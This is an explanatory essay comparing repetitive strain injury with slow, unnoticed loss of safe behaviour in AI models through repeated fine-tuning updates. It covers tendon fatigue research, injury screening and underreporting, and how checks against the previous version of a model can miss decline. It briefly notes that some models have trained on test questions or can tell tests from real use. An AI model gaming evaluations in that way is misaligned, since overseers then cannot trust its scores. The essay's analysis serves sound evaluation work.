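# Repetitive strain injury as an analogy for slow, unnoticed degradation of AI systems

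## What is being compared with repetitive strain injury?

A repetitive strain injury is pain or damage in muscle, tendon or nerve that doctors attribute to repeated loads, none of which would injure anyone alone. Food packing is a typical cause. *Prevalence of tenosynovitis and other injuries of the upper extremities* (Luopajärvi, Kuorinka and colleagues, 1979) compared 152 women who packed food on an assembly line with 133 women who worked as shop assistants. The packers made up to 25,000 movements in a workday, or nearly one a second over an eight-hour shift, as they grasped, stretched their fingers and bent their wrists sideways. A packer whose wrist fails after some years cannot identify one movement that caused it. The packers had significantly more tenosynovitis, an inflammation of the sheath around a tendon, than the shop assistants.

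Developers alter many AI systems in small steps after release, and users constantly send those systems inputs, some of them hostile. The question behind the analogy is whether such steps, each harmless by itself, can add up to a serious loss of ability or safe behaviour even when a check on every step finds nothing wrong. No established body of research makes this comparison. The relevant evidence comes from occupational medicine, statistics and machine learning, mostly from research on other questions.

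### The injury and its names

Canada's workplace health centre, CCOHS, lists seven names for this group of disorders in *Work-related Musculoskeletal Disorders (WMSDs)*, including cumulative trauma disorders and overuse syndrome, and warns that most of the names describe the disorders poorly. "Repetitive strain injury" suggests that repetition is the cause, but awkward postures contribute too. In its description of *Cumulative Trauma Disorders* (1990), the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) advised against the word "injury" because most of the conditions are not injuries in the normal sense and American employers had to record them as illnesses.

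The label covers several distinct conditions, including tenosynovitis, tendonitis, tennis elbow and carpal tunnel syndrome, in which swollen tissue presses on a nerve at the wrist. Matthew Garnett, a US government statistician, said in Tsai's *Q & A from the Report Author of Repetitive Strain Injuries* (2023) that 9% of American adults reported such an injury in the three months before a 2021 survey, and that 44% of those had to limit their usual activities for at least a day. The conditions are not all equally linked to repetitive work. Luopajärvi and colleagues found no significant difference between packers and shop assistants in rates of tennis elbow or tension neck.

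According to CCOHS, bending, gripping and reaching do little harm in daily life. They become hazardous at work when they are repeated continually, often with force, and above all when the pace is fast and leaves too little time to recover. A count of movements alone is therefore a poor measure of exposure, and a count taken in the wrong place can be worse. *Chicken, Pork Plant Workers Face Higher Health Risks, USDA Studies Confirm* (Claims Journal, 2025) describes a study of 1,047 American poultry workers in which risk rose with the number of pieces each worker handled per minute but was not associated with the speed of the processing line. Counting updates to an AI model has the same problem if the count ignores how much each update changed the model.

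An accident differs from a gradual injury, though the line between them is less clear than it looks. British law has had to draw that line for over a century, because state benefit for an injury at work depends on whether an "accident" or a "process" caused it. For a process, the state pays only if the resulting disease is on an official list. The Upper Tribunal reviewed the cases in *David Watson v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), an appeal by a former footballer with probable dementia who had suffered ten documented head injuries and had also headed the ball for some twenty years. In one old case, a worker in a copper-plating shop picked up tiny scratches over about five months and developed blood poisoning. The court treated the scratches as a series of accidents, although nobody could date any of them. In another, a miner used a jarring electric boring machine for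 five months and developed a compressed nerve in the arm. The miner's claim failed because the injury counted as the result of a process. A slate worker whose lungs had filled with silica dust lost for the same reason. Lord Porter conceded that one could call each particle a separate accident, but thought the description unreal.

The tribunal judge named frequency and perceptibility among the factors that separate the two, held that no single factor is decisive, and sent the footballer's case back for a fresh hearing. Both factors apply fairly well to AI. A change to a model's weights is made by someone on a particular date, so it is more like one of the ten head injuries, while an ordinary input is one among millions and is closer to a particle of silica.

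### What can change in an AI system

The systems are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* how developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images.

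Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, W, containing about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two smaller grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, one for every 256 in W, but this can still change the model's behaviour substantially. The developer can keep BA as a removable part or merge it into W, in which case the next round of training starts from the altered weights.

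Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model less likely to cause harm. Much of it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A safety score is the rate at which a model behaves safely on a fixed set of tests, often the share of harmful requests it refuses.

An update here means any change to a model's weights after deployment, whether a fine-tuning run or a single edit. Updates are routine. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who keep released models current through repeated fine-tuning, which lets capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds while maintaining stability". If the analogy with repetitive strain injury holds, losses may also accumulate through the same repeated updates.

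Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The model works from its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the system has added. Each input the system processes this way is an exposure. Exposures don't normally accumulate across conversations, because the context is discarded when a conversation ends, but there are two exceptions. Many systems have a stored memory, which consists of notes saved outside the model that the software later puts back into the context. A developer may also collect conversations and train on them, which turns the exposures into an update to the weights.

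Developers mostly check whether any of this has done harm by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Some models have trained on the test questions, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

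### Four claims and their tests

The analogy bundles together four claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Small doses add up.
2. Each dose is too small to notice.
3. Harm exists before it shows.
4. A check on each dose misses the total.

The claim that small losses add up means that most updates lower the safety score. The total loss always equals the sum of the changes at each update, even when some updates raise the score and offset others. If twenty updates each lower the score by half a percentage point, the model loses ten points. If each update is instead as likely to raise the score by half a point as to lower it, the typical net change is half a point times the square root of twenty, or a little over two points.

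An experiment that supports the claim would therefore show degradation that keeps growing with the number of updates. It would also apply each update alone to the original model, to check that no single one explains the result. If one update in twenty did nearly all the harm, the degradation would be more like an injury from an accident than one from repetitive strain. The claim fails if the changes cancel out, or if the degradation levels off early and later updates add nothing to it. A comparison with the same amount of training done in one run would show whether dividing it into small steps matters, or only the total amount.

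Whether a change is "too small to notice" depends on both its size and the test used to detect it. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each check uses a fresh random sample of 1,000. Two such checks will often differ by up to about two percentage points by chance, so a real drop of half a point would be hard to detect. With samples of 100,000, it would be clear. The claim that a change is too small to notice holds for an update if its effect, when applied to the original model, is within the noise of the tests developers use. If a single update causes a clear drop, the claim is false for that update, and there is little left for the comparison with strain to explain.

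The hardest claim to test is that harm exists before it shows. A survey of an American poultry plant suggests what the evidence might look like. In *High Prevalence of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome among Poultry Workers*, Ramsey and Musolin (2015) report that 76% of the employees who took a nerve test had abnormal results, while 34% met the full definition of carpal tunnel syndrome, which also required symptoms. The test detected abnormalities that complaints alone did not reveal. But a single survey cannot show how many of the workers with abnormal results and no syndrome would have gone on to develop it.

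Latent damage in a model is a change that makes later failure more likely but does not yet appear on the tests in use, so detecting it also requires a second kind of test. One could confirm that the original and updated models have matching safety scores, then put both under the same further stress, such as another round of fine-tuning or a harder set of attacks. If the updated model fails sooner, the claim of latent damage has support. If both withstand it equally well, the matching scores were accurate. The experiment has to include the original because of the evaluation gap: benchmarks can miss weaknesses that a model had from the start, and those are not evidence of wear. Without some independent measurement, the claim is worthless, because anyone could say that a healthy model has damage that has yet to show.

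Developers can test each new version against the one just before it (a previous-version check) or against one unchanging reference version (a fixed-baseline check). In the example of twenty half-point losses, every update would usually pass the previous-version check, but the fixed-baseline check would probably detect the decline around the fifth or sixth update. A record of updates that all passed, ending in a version that fails against the original, would support the claim. Evidence that developers already compare with a fixed baseline, and act on the result, would count heavily against it as a description of what developers do. British benefit rules contain a simple remedy for small losses that add up. The government's guide to *Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefits* (2026) sets a threshold of 14% disablement, below which a claimant receives nothing. But officials can add together the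 effects of several accidents or diseases, so three accidents that each leave a worker 5% disabled would qualify the worker for a pension.

Adding up small losses reveals damage only when each loss is measurable. If the damage is latent, the score has not changed, so comparing the system with its original version misses the damage, as does comparing it with last week's version. A check can therefore fail because it uses the wrong reference version or the wrong test, and each problem needs its own fix.

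### Recovery, sudden failure and deliberate trades

The analogy may be weakest on recovery, because bodies repair themselves between loads. In the early stage of the disorder, according to CCOHS, the ache disappears overnight and on days off, and work performance does not drop. Kurppa, Viikari-Juntura and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of tenosynovitis or peritendinitis and epicondylitis in a meat-processing factory*, followed 715 employees for 31 months and found that about a quarter of the female packers developed an inflamed tendon or tendon sheath each year, compared with under 1% of staff in light jobs. Most of those who took sick leave returned to the same work.

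A strained wrist can heal with rest, but a model's weights stay where the last update left them. Unlike the wrist, though, the model can be returned to an earlier state if the developer has kept an exact copy. Going back loses whatever the later updates gained, so it matters more whether a developer can restore the lost behaviour and keep those gains. A recovered score is not enough to show this, because the repaired model should also withstand further load as well as the original did.

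Damage that builds up slowly can cause a sudden failure. Metal under repeated stress, for example, can look sound until it snaps, which engineers call fatigue failure. A model's safety score might fall a little with each update, or it might stay level for a long time and then collapse. A trend line would reveal the gradual decline early, but warning of a sudden collapse would require a measure of latent damage. To call a collapse cumulative, one also has to show that the last update would have done little harm to the original model, since otherwise that update alone could explain the collapse.

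Developers sometimes accept a loss deliberately. A developer whose chatbot refuses harmless questions about medicines may train it to refuse less often, knowing that it will also refuse slightly fewer harmful ones. If the developer measured that loss and accepted it, the model has changed as intended and "damage" is the wrong word. The loss does count as damage if nobody checked for it, or if another way of training would have brought the same gain without it. This is so even if someone carried out the update on purpose, just as the Upper Tribunal held that an intended act at work can still be an accident. A long series of losses is also harder to describe as a "trade" than a single one, because a team that accepts a loss of one point on twenty separate occasions may never have considered whether it would accept a loss of twenty.

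## How do small loads injure tissue, and how well is this established?

The main mechanical explanation of repetitive strain injury is fatigue failure, an engineering concept in which a material breaks under many loads that are each well below its strength. *Musculoskeletal disorders as a fatigue failure process* (Gallagher and Schall, 2017) argues that tendon, ligament, cartilage and bone wear out in the same way as parts of bridges and aircraft. If this is right, one mechanism explains why force, repetition, awkward posture and vibration all raise the risk of injury, since an awkward posture increases the load on a tissue and vibration is a rapid series of loads.

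"Fatigue" here does not mean tiredness, which protects muscle. *Tissue Mechanobiology* (2001), a National Research Council and Institute of Medicine review of laboratory research, reports that an overworked muscle usually stops contracting before it suffers lasting damage. Tendons, which only transmit the muscle's pull, have no such protection.

### How repeated loads break a material

Fatigue failure starts with microscopic fissures. In *Examining the Interaction of Force and Repetition on Musculoskeletal Disorder Risk*, Gallagher and Heberger (2013) describe how further loads widen these fissures at a rate that depends on both the size and number of the loads. Stress concentrates around a damaged spot, so a load that intact tissue could carry easily can extend the damage. A small area of damage is enough to injure a worker if it sets off inflammation, even if the tendon doesn't snap.

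Henderson, Cudworth and colleagues (2022), in *Tensile fatigue strength and endurance limit of human meniscus*, followed the process by pulling strips of meniscus, the pad of cartilage inside the knee, four times a second. The strips lengthened quickly at first, then slowly and steadily for a long period, then quickly again until they tore. They failed after losing about a fifth of their stiffness, and until then they had carried the full load on every pull.

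To find out how long a material lasts, researchers load specimens at a fixed percentage of their strength and count the cycles until each one breaks. Repeating this at several loads gives a curve that relates load to cycles until failure. Schechtman and Bader (1997), in *In vitro fatigue of human tendons*, tested 90 tendon specimens from human feet, at loads between 10% and 90% of strength. Their results fit the equation

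S = 101.3 − 14.8 log₁₀ N

where S is the load as a percentage of strength and N is the median number of cycles to failure. At 40% of strength, log₁₀ N is (101.3 − 40) / 14.8, or 4.14, so a typical tendon lasts about 13,900 cycles. At 60% it lasts about 620.

Van Hooren (2025) points out in *Rethinking Acute Sports Injuries* that the relation between load and the number of loading cycles a tissue can take is logarithmic, so a small change in load makes a large difference. Lowering the load on a foot tendon from 45% to 40% of its strength more than doubles the number of cycles it can take. The same force can also be a larger share of one person's tissue strength than another's. In an example from Gallagher and Schall, a force of 3 kilonewtons on the spine is half the strength of one person's vertebrae and a quarter of another's.

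### Is any load small enough to be harmless?

Many engineered materials have an endurance limit, usually around 30% of their strength. Loads below this limit never cause failure, no matter how often they are repeated. If tissue had such a limit, a worker could repeat loads below it indefinitely without accumulating damage.

The foot tendons showed no sign of a load limit below which they would not fail. Even at 10% of their strength, in tests that ran for about 70 hours, the number of cycles to failure still followed the equation. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine mention a limit of 30% for living vertebrae, but only as a hypothesis, and the experiments behind it don't support it very well. In those experiments, spine segments loaded at 20% to 30% of their strength had a one in ten chance of failing within 5,000 cycles, which industrial work can easily impose in two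 weeks.

Henderson and colleagues do give a limit for the meniscus, at 10% of strength, but they define it differently, as the stress the tissue can survive for 250 million cycles, their figure for an average lifetime of use. The limit is also a long extrapolation, because their lightest load was 30% of strength and they stopped each test at a million cycles. At four pulls a second, a million cycles takes about three days, while 250 million would take two years. A third of the strips were still intact when the test stopped, so the researchers had to estimate those strips' lifespans from how fast they were stretching.

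None of these tests establishes a load that dead tissue can bear forever. If people can repeat light movements for decades without injury, it may be because living tissue repairs itself.

### Adding up unequal loads

Most jobs mix light and heavy loads. Engineers combine them with the damage sum, which Palmgren proposed in 1924 and Miner later tested on metals. For each level of load, one divides the number of cycles applied (n) by the number that would cause failure at that level (N), and then adds the results:

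D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

The material should fail when D reaches 1. Gallagher and Schall work through a task that loads a tendon 15 times at 60% of its strength, 100 times at 50% and 700 times at 40%. They assume the tendon would fail after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cycles at those respective levels. The table shows their result alongside the foot-tendon equation's result for the same task.

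| Load (% of strength) | Cycles in the task | Cycles to failure, Gallagher and Schall's example | Damage | Cycles to failure, foot-tendon equation | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.015 | about 620 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | about 2,900 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 700 | 100,000 | 0.007 | about 13,900 | 0.050 |
| Total | 815 | | 0.032 | | about 0.11 |

In the example, the task uses up about 3% of the tendon's life, and the 15 heaviest loads do more than twice as much damage as the 700 lightest. Gallagher and Schall conclude that looking at repetition alone would direct attention to the wrong part of the job. That conclusion depends on their round numbers. With the measured equation, the total damage is more than three times as large and the ranking reverses, with the 700 lightest loads doing the most damage. One pull at 60% does about 22 times as much damage as one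 pull at 40%, but the task contains 47 times as many of the lighter pulls. A single heavy load always does more damage than a single light one, but whether heavy loads cause most of a day's damage depends on how steeply damage rises with load in that tissue.

The sum is an approximation, and Gallagher and Schall list several reasons for caution. Some materials fail at a total above or below 1. Local concentrations of stress can shorten a material's life, and rearrangement of its molecules can lengthen it. The sum also ignores the order of the loads, which matters in bone. When experimenters loaded pieces of human bone at two levels in succession, the rule overestimated the bone's life if the heavy loads came first and underestimated it if the light loads came first. Stress concentration is a likely reason, since early heavy loads can cause damage that later light loads extend.

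Doing the same arithmetic for an AI model would require knowing how many updates of each size the model can absorb before its safety score falls too low. The tendon example suggests that a guess isn't good enough, because changing only the number of cycles to failure changed which part of the task looked dangerous. The order of the updates might also matter. If a large update makes a model less able to withstand later small ones, testing each update alone on the original model would understate the harm.

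### Damage minus healing

At 25% of the tendon's strength, the foot-tendon equation gives a life of about 143,000 cycles. Gallagher and Heberger cite an estimate that normal activity loads a tendon to somewhat less than 25% of its strength. At the full 25%, a person who took 3,000 steps a day with each leg would reach 143,000 cycles in about seven weeks. In *The implications of the adaptable fatigue quality of tendons for their construction*, Ker reports that tendons from the legs of wallabies and sheep ruptured after roughly three hours when the maximum stress was one that could have occurred in life. Sheep walk for years, so either their tendons are rarely under such stress or repair keeps pace with the damage.

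The engineer C. D. Nash added repair to the damage sum in 1966. Over a period in which disease and ageing play no part, the equation is

D(t) = Dₛ(t) − H(t)

where D(t) is the net damage, Dₛ(t) is the damage from load, which the damage sum can estimate, and H(t) is the healing. Damage builds up only when load causes it faster than the body repairs it. H(t) is the weak point of the equation, because hardly anyone has measured it in people. Gallagher and Heberger suggest a rate of about 1% a day. They take it from studies of tendons and ligaments that regained strength after a period without load, which may not be how a tendon recovers from overwork.

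A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose a worker does the task from the table once a day, using up 0.032 of the tendon's fatigue life each time. Without healing, the tendon would fail after about 31 days. If healing removed 0.01 of the damage a day, it would last about 45 days. If the worker did only a quarter of the task, the daily damage would be 0.008, healing would keep up, and the tendon would never fail. Repair can therefore make a small daily amount of loading safe, even in a tissue where every load does some damage. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a percentage of strength regained as a share of fatigue life.

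Short pauses between loads help by lowering the average stress on the tissue, not by giving it time to heal. Gallagher and Schall compare a cycle in which the tissue is under load for 40% of the time with one in which it is under load for 70%. By a cautious engineering formula, the tissue lasts about 5,700 cycles at 40% and about 1,400 at 70%. A more generous formula gives 19,300 and 12,150. Tendon takes weeks, months or years to rebuild, so a gap of a few seconds is too short for repair. Tendon, ligament and cartilage also have a poor blood supply, which slows repair, and they often never regain their original strength. In *A potential new role for myofibroblasts in remodeling*, rat knee tendons that had gone through 7,200 loading cycles were still about 20% less stiff than normal ten weeks later.

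Tissue also weakens without load, so complete rest isn't a solution. Astronauts can lose up to 20% of their muscle mass on flights of five to eleven days, and up to 2% of their bone density a month. In one experiment that Gallagher and Schall cite, 14 weeks of exercise made the Achilles tendon stiffer when each effort stretched it by 4.5%, but the same amount of exercise had no such effect at 3%. Some fairly heavy loading therefore strengthens a tendon, and the loads that strengthen tissue are not much smaller than those that break it down. The damage sum leaves out this benefit because it counts every load only as damage, which is correct for a steel beam but not for living tissue.

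### Evidence from tissue, animals and workers

The strongest evidence for fatigue failure comes from laboratory tests. In all the tissues that Gallagher and Schall review, including tendon, ligament, cartilage and segments of spine, the tissue failed after far fewer cycles when the load was heavier. There is therefore no serious doubt that tissue can fail in this way. The tests are weaker evidence of how often this happens to workers, because they use dead tissue, which cannot repair itself, and most end in a complete rupture, which few workers suffer.

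Van Hooren thinks the mechanism may also explain some injuries that look like accidents. Two common sports injuries, a torn hamstring and a torn knee ligament, usually happen at a moment the athlete can identify. But in three cases where researchers happened to be recording a runner when a hamstring was injured, the stride that injured it did not differ notably from the strides before it. In cadavers, repeated simulated jump landings tore the knee ligament at loads well below its strength, and ligament tissue from injured patients had similar microscopic damage. If Van Hooren is right, an injury with a definite date can still result from a gradual process, which makes the legal line between accident and process harder to draw. Van Hooren acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The hamstring recordings yielded estimates only for the whole muscle, so they could have missed overstretching in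 one small part of it.

Animal experiments can test living tissue, which heals as well as breaks down. In *The interaction of force and repetition on musculoskeletal and neural tissue responses*, Barbe, Gallagher and colleagues (2013) trained rats to reach through an opening and pull a handle for food, two hours a day, three days a week, for 12 weeks. Each of four groups had a different target, combining either two or four pulls a minute with either 15% or 53% of maximum pulling force. If tissue is injured by fatigue failure, force and repetition should interact, so that extra repetition does little harm when the force is low and a great deal when it is high.

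Several results fit that prediction. Damage to tendon and cartilage was worst in the rats that pulled hard and often. Their forearm muscles had about 17 fibres per square millimetre that immune cells had invaded, compared with fewer than one in any other group. These rats also lost bone, while those that pulled either hard or often, but not both, had signs of bone growth. Other results did not fit, because grip strength fell in both high-force groups whatever the target rate, and inflammation of the nerve at the wrist also depended mainly on force.

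The rats did not keep to their targets, which weakens the comparison. By the last week, the "low repetition, high force" group was making 5.8 pulls a minute, more than the 5.0 in the "high repetition, low force" group. The group with high targets for both repetition and force made 9.3. Some of the extra damage in that group may have come from pulling about 60% more often than any other group.

The same laboratory also has evidence that wear is only part of the mechanism. When the researchers gave anti-inflammatory drugs to rats that kept doing the hardest task, the cartilage stayed intact. The loads were the same, so the body's inflammatory response must have caused much of the damage. A metal beam has no such response, and the damage sum does not account for it.

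For human workers, the main support is the review by Gallagher and Heberger. They found 12 studies that let them judge whether force and repetition interact, and saw evidence of an interaction in 10. The disorders ranged from carpal tunnel syndrome to low back pain. Data that Silverstein, Fine and Armstrong published in 1987 show the typical pattern. High force added 0.8 percentage points to the risk of a disorder among workers whose tasks were not very repetitive, and 7.7 points among those whose tasks were highly repetitive.

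Ten out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. In many of the studies, the original researchers had not tested for an interaction, and Gallagher and Heberger inferred one from the pattern of the results. For two studies, they divided the workers into high and low groups themselves after the data had been collected. Most of the studies were also cross-sectional, meaning they measured work and health at the same time. Such studies can miss workers who have already left because of pain, and cannot establish that the work came before the disorder.

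Only two of the studies followed workers over time, and neither supports the interaction in new cases. One is hard to interpret because it had lost many of the workers with the most demanding jobs by the follow-up. The other, by Thomsen and colleagues (2007), was the highest-scoring study in the review. The hand pain workers already had when it began followed the expected pattern, but new hand pain did not. Compared with workers in non-repetitive jobs, the odds ratio for new pain rose with more repetition from 1.2 to 1.9 when force was low and from 1.4 to 2.1 when force was high, so repetition added the same amount at both levels. This counts against the pattern that fatigue failure predicts, although demanding work still raised the risk of new pain.

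Later evidence is more favourable. Gallagher and Schall cite a 2015 prospective study that pooled data on 2,474 workers and found that, of the measures of load, forceful repetition was most closely associated with new carpal tunnel syndrome. Overall, there is good evidence that forceful, repetitive work injures people, but the evidence that it does so by fatigue failure is suggestive and comes mostly from tests on dead tissue, one rat model and cross-sectional surveys.

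### The dispute over causes

The public argument about repetitive strain injury concerned much lighter work. In the early 1980s, large numbers of Australian office workers, many of them keyboard operators, developed lasting arm pain that doctors diagnosed as repetitive strain injury. Compensation claims rose steeply, then fell in the second half of the decade, although offices were using more keyboards than ever. Nortin Hadler, an American rheumatologist and one of the best-known critics of the diagnosis, argued that arm pain is an ordinary part of life and that nobody had found tissue damage to explain it in most of these workers. He attributed the harm largely to the label and to a compensation system that made people keep proving they were ill.

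The timing of the epidemic is a problem for a purely mechanical explanation, because if typing wore out tendons, injuries should have kept pace with typing. Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that claims are a poor measure of disease, since publicity, employers' attitudes and court outcomes all affect whether a worker with a sore arm files one. Employers also changed desks, workloads and breaks in response to the epidemic. Labelling also can't easily explain why inflamed tendons were so much more common among packers than among staff in light jobs at the meat-processing factory that Kurppa and colleagues followed.

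Hadler's point about missing tissue damage also has some laboratory support. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine call the link between load on the spine and back pain uncertain, partly because scans find worn discs in many adults who have no pain. Even for tendons, where the evidence for mechanical damage is stronger, *Successive tendon injury in an in vivo rat overload model* describes the origin of tendon disease as "largely unknown". Some definitions obscure this uncertainty by assuming a mechanical cause. The review *Skeletal muscle overuse injury*, for example, defines its subject as damage from repeated or excessive stress that exceeds the muscle's capacity for repair. A doctor using that definition still has to find out whether a patient in pain has such an injury.

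The evidence that keyboard use causes carpal tunnel syndrome is weak and inconsistent, even though the condition became a symbol of office work. This weakens the fatigue account less than it may seem to, because typing combines high repetition with very low force. In the studies that Gallagher and Heberger reviewed, more repetition at low force usually increased risk modestly and sometimes not at all. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine estimate that pinching with a force of 4 kilograms puts between 70 and 230 newtons on a finger tendon that can bear about 1,500, or roughly 5% to 15% of its strength. A keystroke takes far less force than such a pinch. Barbe and colleagues cite a study in which people who worked at screens for more than 20 hours a week had more of one inflammatory protein in their blood than people who did so for under two hours a day. But that difference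 can't show which tissue was injured, if any, or that typing was responsible.

The evidence of injury can be strong for heavy packing work and weak for keyboard use, so a result for one doesn't settle the question for the other. Much of the dispute came from using one name for both.

Specialists who accept that work causes these injuries still disagree about the mechanism. *Theories of musculoskeletal injury causation* treats cumulative load as one of several theories. In another, injury results from tasks that tire some muscles more than others and so unbalance the body's movements, and in a third, from single exertions beyond what the tissue can tolerate. The review suggests that all the mechanisms operate together, to different degrees in different cases. It also describes cumulative load as the product of load and repetition, which conflicts with the damage sum. In the example from Gallagher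 and Schall, that product is 31 times larger for the 700 light pulls than for the 15 heavy ones, but by their damage sum the heavy pulls are twice as harmful. Nail-Ulloa and colleagues (2025) write that standard limits on cumulative load still need further research, so designers of workplace scoring tools have no agreed threshold.

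## Why is the injury noticed late, and how did workplace checks change?

Damage to a tendon or nerve can go unnoticed for years, for three reasons. Tissue can change before it hurts, workers in pain often tell nobody at work, and employers who check one task at a time can approve every task in a shift that is too strenuous overall. Fixing one of these problems does little for the others. For example, a better test of the tissue would not make anyone report pain.

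### Damage without pain

Some of the clearest examples come from the Achilles tendon, which joins the calf muscle to the heel. *Patients with Achilles Tendon Rupture Have a Degenerated Contralateral Achilles Tendon* cites work by Kannus and colleagues, who found degeneration in most of the tendons they examined after a spontaneous rupture. A torn tendon is poor evidence by itself, because the tear may have caused some of the changes. The study avoids this problem by using ultrasound to examine the tendon in the other leg. In people who had recently torn one Achilles tendon, the other, painless tendon was softer in its upper third than the tendons of healthy volunteers.

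Tissue samples also show that part of a tendon can degenerate without hurting. *Chronic Achilles tendinopathy*, a survey of surgical findings, reported degeneration in 90% of samples from painful parts of the tendon and 20% of samples from painless parts.

Pain is an unreliable warning of a tendon rupture. *The Risk of Achilles Tendon Rupture in the Patients with Achilles Tendinopathy* cites two small studies with very different results. In one, 5% of 176 patients with a rupture had felt earlier symptoms in the tendon, and in the other, 44% of 25 had. *Incidence rates of tendinopathies and non-traumatic tendon ruptures in Hong Kong* used hospital records and found that only 0.3% of patients whose shoulder tendons tore without an accident had an earlier diagnosis of disease in those tendons. But such records miss everyone who put up with the pain or saw a private doctor, so they can't show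 how many patients had no pain before the tear.

Studies of the wrist offer better evidence because researchers have tested people without symptoms and then followed them over time. The test sends a small electric pulse along the median nerve, which passes through the carpal tunnel, and compares its travel time with that of a pulse along the neighbouring ulnar nerve, which runs outside it. A median nerve pulse that lags by more than half a millisecond usually counts as abnormal. In earlier surveys, about a quarter of active workers had such a lag in at least one hand, and about half of those workers had no symptoms.

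Werner, Franzblau and colleagues (1997), in *Use of screening nerve conduction studies for predicting future carpal tunnel syndrome*, followed symptom-free workers with slowed nerve conduction for an average of 17 months. By then 12% had developed symptoms, compared with 10% of similar workers with normal nerve conduction. They concluded that the test did not predict illness, but they also calculated that their small sample could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30% against 10%.

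A longer follow-up gave a different result. In *Prolonged median sensory latency as a predictor of future carpal tunnel syndrome*, Werner, Gell and colleagues (2001) report that after an average of 70 months, in what seems to be the same group, 23% of those with slowed nerves had symptoms, compared with 6% of the others. Slowed nerves were an early sign after all, but the difference took years to appear, and most people with slowed nerves still had no symptoms. A test for latent damage in an AI model could similarly miss the damage if it applied too little further stress before comparing the updated model with the original.

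*A Longitudinal Study of Industrial and Clerical Workers* (Gell, Werner and colleagues, 2005) followed 432 workers for 5.4 years, and 29 of them developed carpal tunnel syndrome. At the start, 48% of those 29 had slowed nerves, compared with 12% of the workers who did not develop it. These figures imply that about 23% of workers with slowed nerves developed the syndrome, compared with about 4% of the rest. The risk rose with the length of the nerve delay, even among workers whose delay was within the normal range.

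Workers who already had numbness, tingling, burning or pain in the hand also had about five times the odds of developing the syndrome. Gell and colleagues suggest that symptoms may sometimes come before any slowing of the nerve. If so, pain can start before there is damage, or at least before this test can detect it.

### The cost of acting on early signs

Some American employers test the nerves of people they are about to hire and turn away those with abnormal results. *The Effectiveness of Post-Offer Pre-placement Nerve Conduction Screening for Carpal Tunnel Syndrome* (Dale, Gardner and colleagues, 2014) evaluated this screening in 1,027 new recruits. Their employers did not see the results, so nobody lost a job over them. A quarter of the recruits had an abnormal result. Over an average of 3.7 years, those recruits reported new diagnoses of carpal tunnel syndrome at 5.5 times the rate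 of the others.

The test is less useful than it sounds because the syndrome was uncommon, with only 33 diagnoses in the whole group. Depending on the measurement and the cut-off, between 6.4% and 18.5% of recruits with an abnormal result later reported a diagnosis. The version that caught the most future cases missed a third of them. To avoid one case, an employer using it would have to test 54 recruits and would wrongly reject seven of them.

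Whether screening saves money depends on the price of the test. If any abnormality counted as a fail, an employer would have to test 1,317 people to fill 987 jobs, and could expect about 10 cases among those hired instead of 23. At $150 a test and $20,000 a case, the employer would pay about $398,000 with screening and $460,000 without. Including the other costs of processing extra applicants raises the price to $358 per person tested, and the total with screening to about $671,000. Dale and colleagues think $20,000 a case is very likely too high.

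These results count against using the test to refuse people work. They are weaker evidence against using it to decide who should have lighter duties or another examination, where a false alarm does much less harm. They also show why a first-day measurement matters. An employer who tested these recruits only after several years would have found many slowed nerves and might have blamed the job for damage that predated it.

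### Pain that nobody reports

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because it includes needle injuries and assaults as well as strain. The table covers only pain and strain, and adds two recent surveys. *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, by Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025), examined line speed and injury risk in poultry plants, and is summarised in Faunalytics' *Most Chicken Slaughterhouse Workers At High Risk For Injury*. The other survey, described in the National Safety Council's *NSC Study Finds Major Perception Gap Between Workers and Safety Leaders*, covered 1,000 workers across several industries.

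| Workers | Problem | Where they could report it | Did not report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room cleaners | Pain linked to work | Management | 67% | Kyung and colleagues |
| Hotel room cleaners | Pain linked to work | Compensation scheme | 74% | Kyung and colleagues |
| Nursing home staff | Low back pain | Compensation scheme | 91% | Kyung and colleagues |
| Poultry workers | Pain linked to work | Supervisor or company clinic | 44% | Faunalytics |
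| Various industries | Pain at work | Not specified | Nearly 30% | National Safety Council |

The compensation figures exaggerate how often injured workers keep quiet, since a worker with a sore back who has lost no pay and needs no treatment has little to claim. But they do help show when workers file. In *Why most workers with occupational repetitive trauma do not file*, Rosenman and colleagues (2000) interviewed 1,598 people in Michigan whom doctors had diagnosed with work-related disorders of the neck, arm or lower back. Only a quarter had filed a claim. Among those who had missed more than a week of work, three-quarters had filed, according to Kyung and colleagues. An employer who relies on claims will therefore hear mainly about people who are already badly hurt.

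Most of those interviewed were unionised car workers. According to the trade site WorkCompCentral's account of the study, 59% of those who did not file said their injury wasn't serious enough. That is a reasonable view of a mild ache, so a condition that starts with mild aches gets recorded late.

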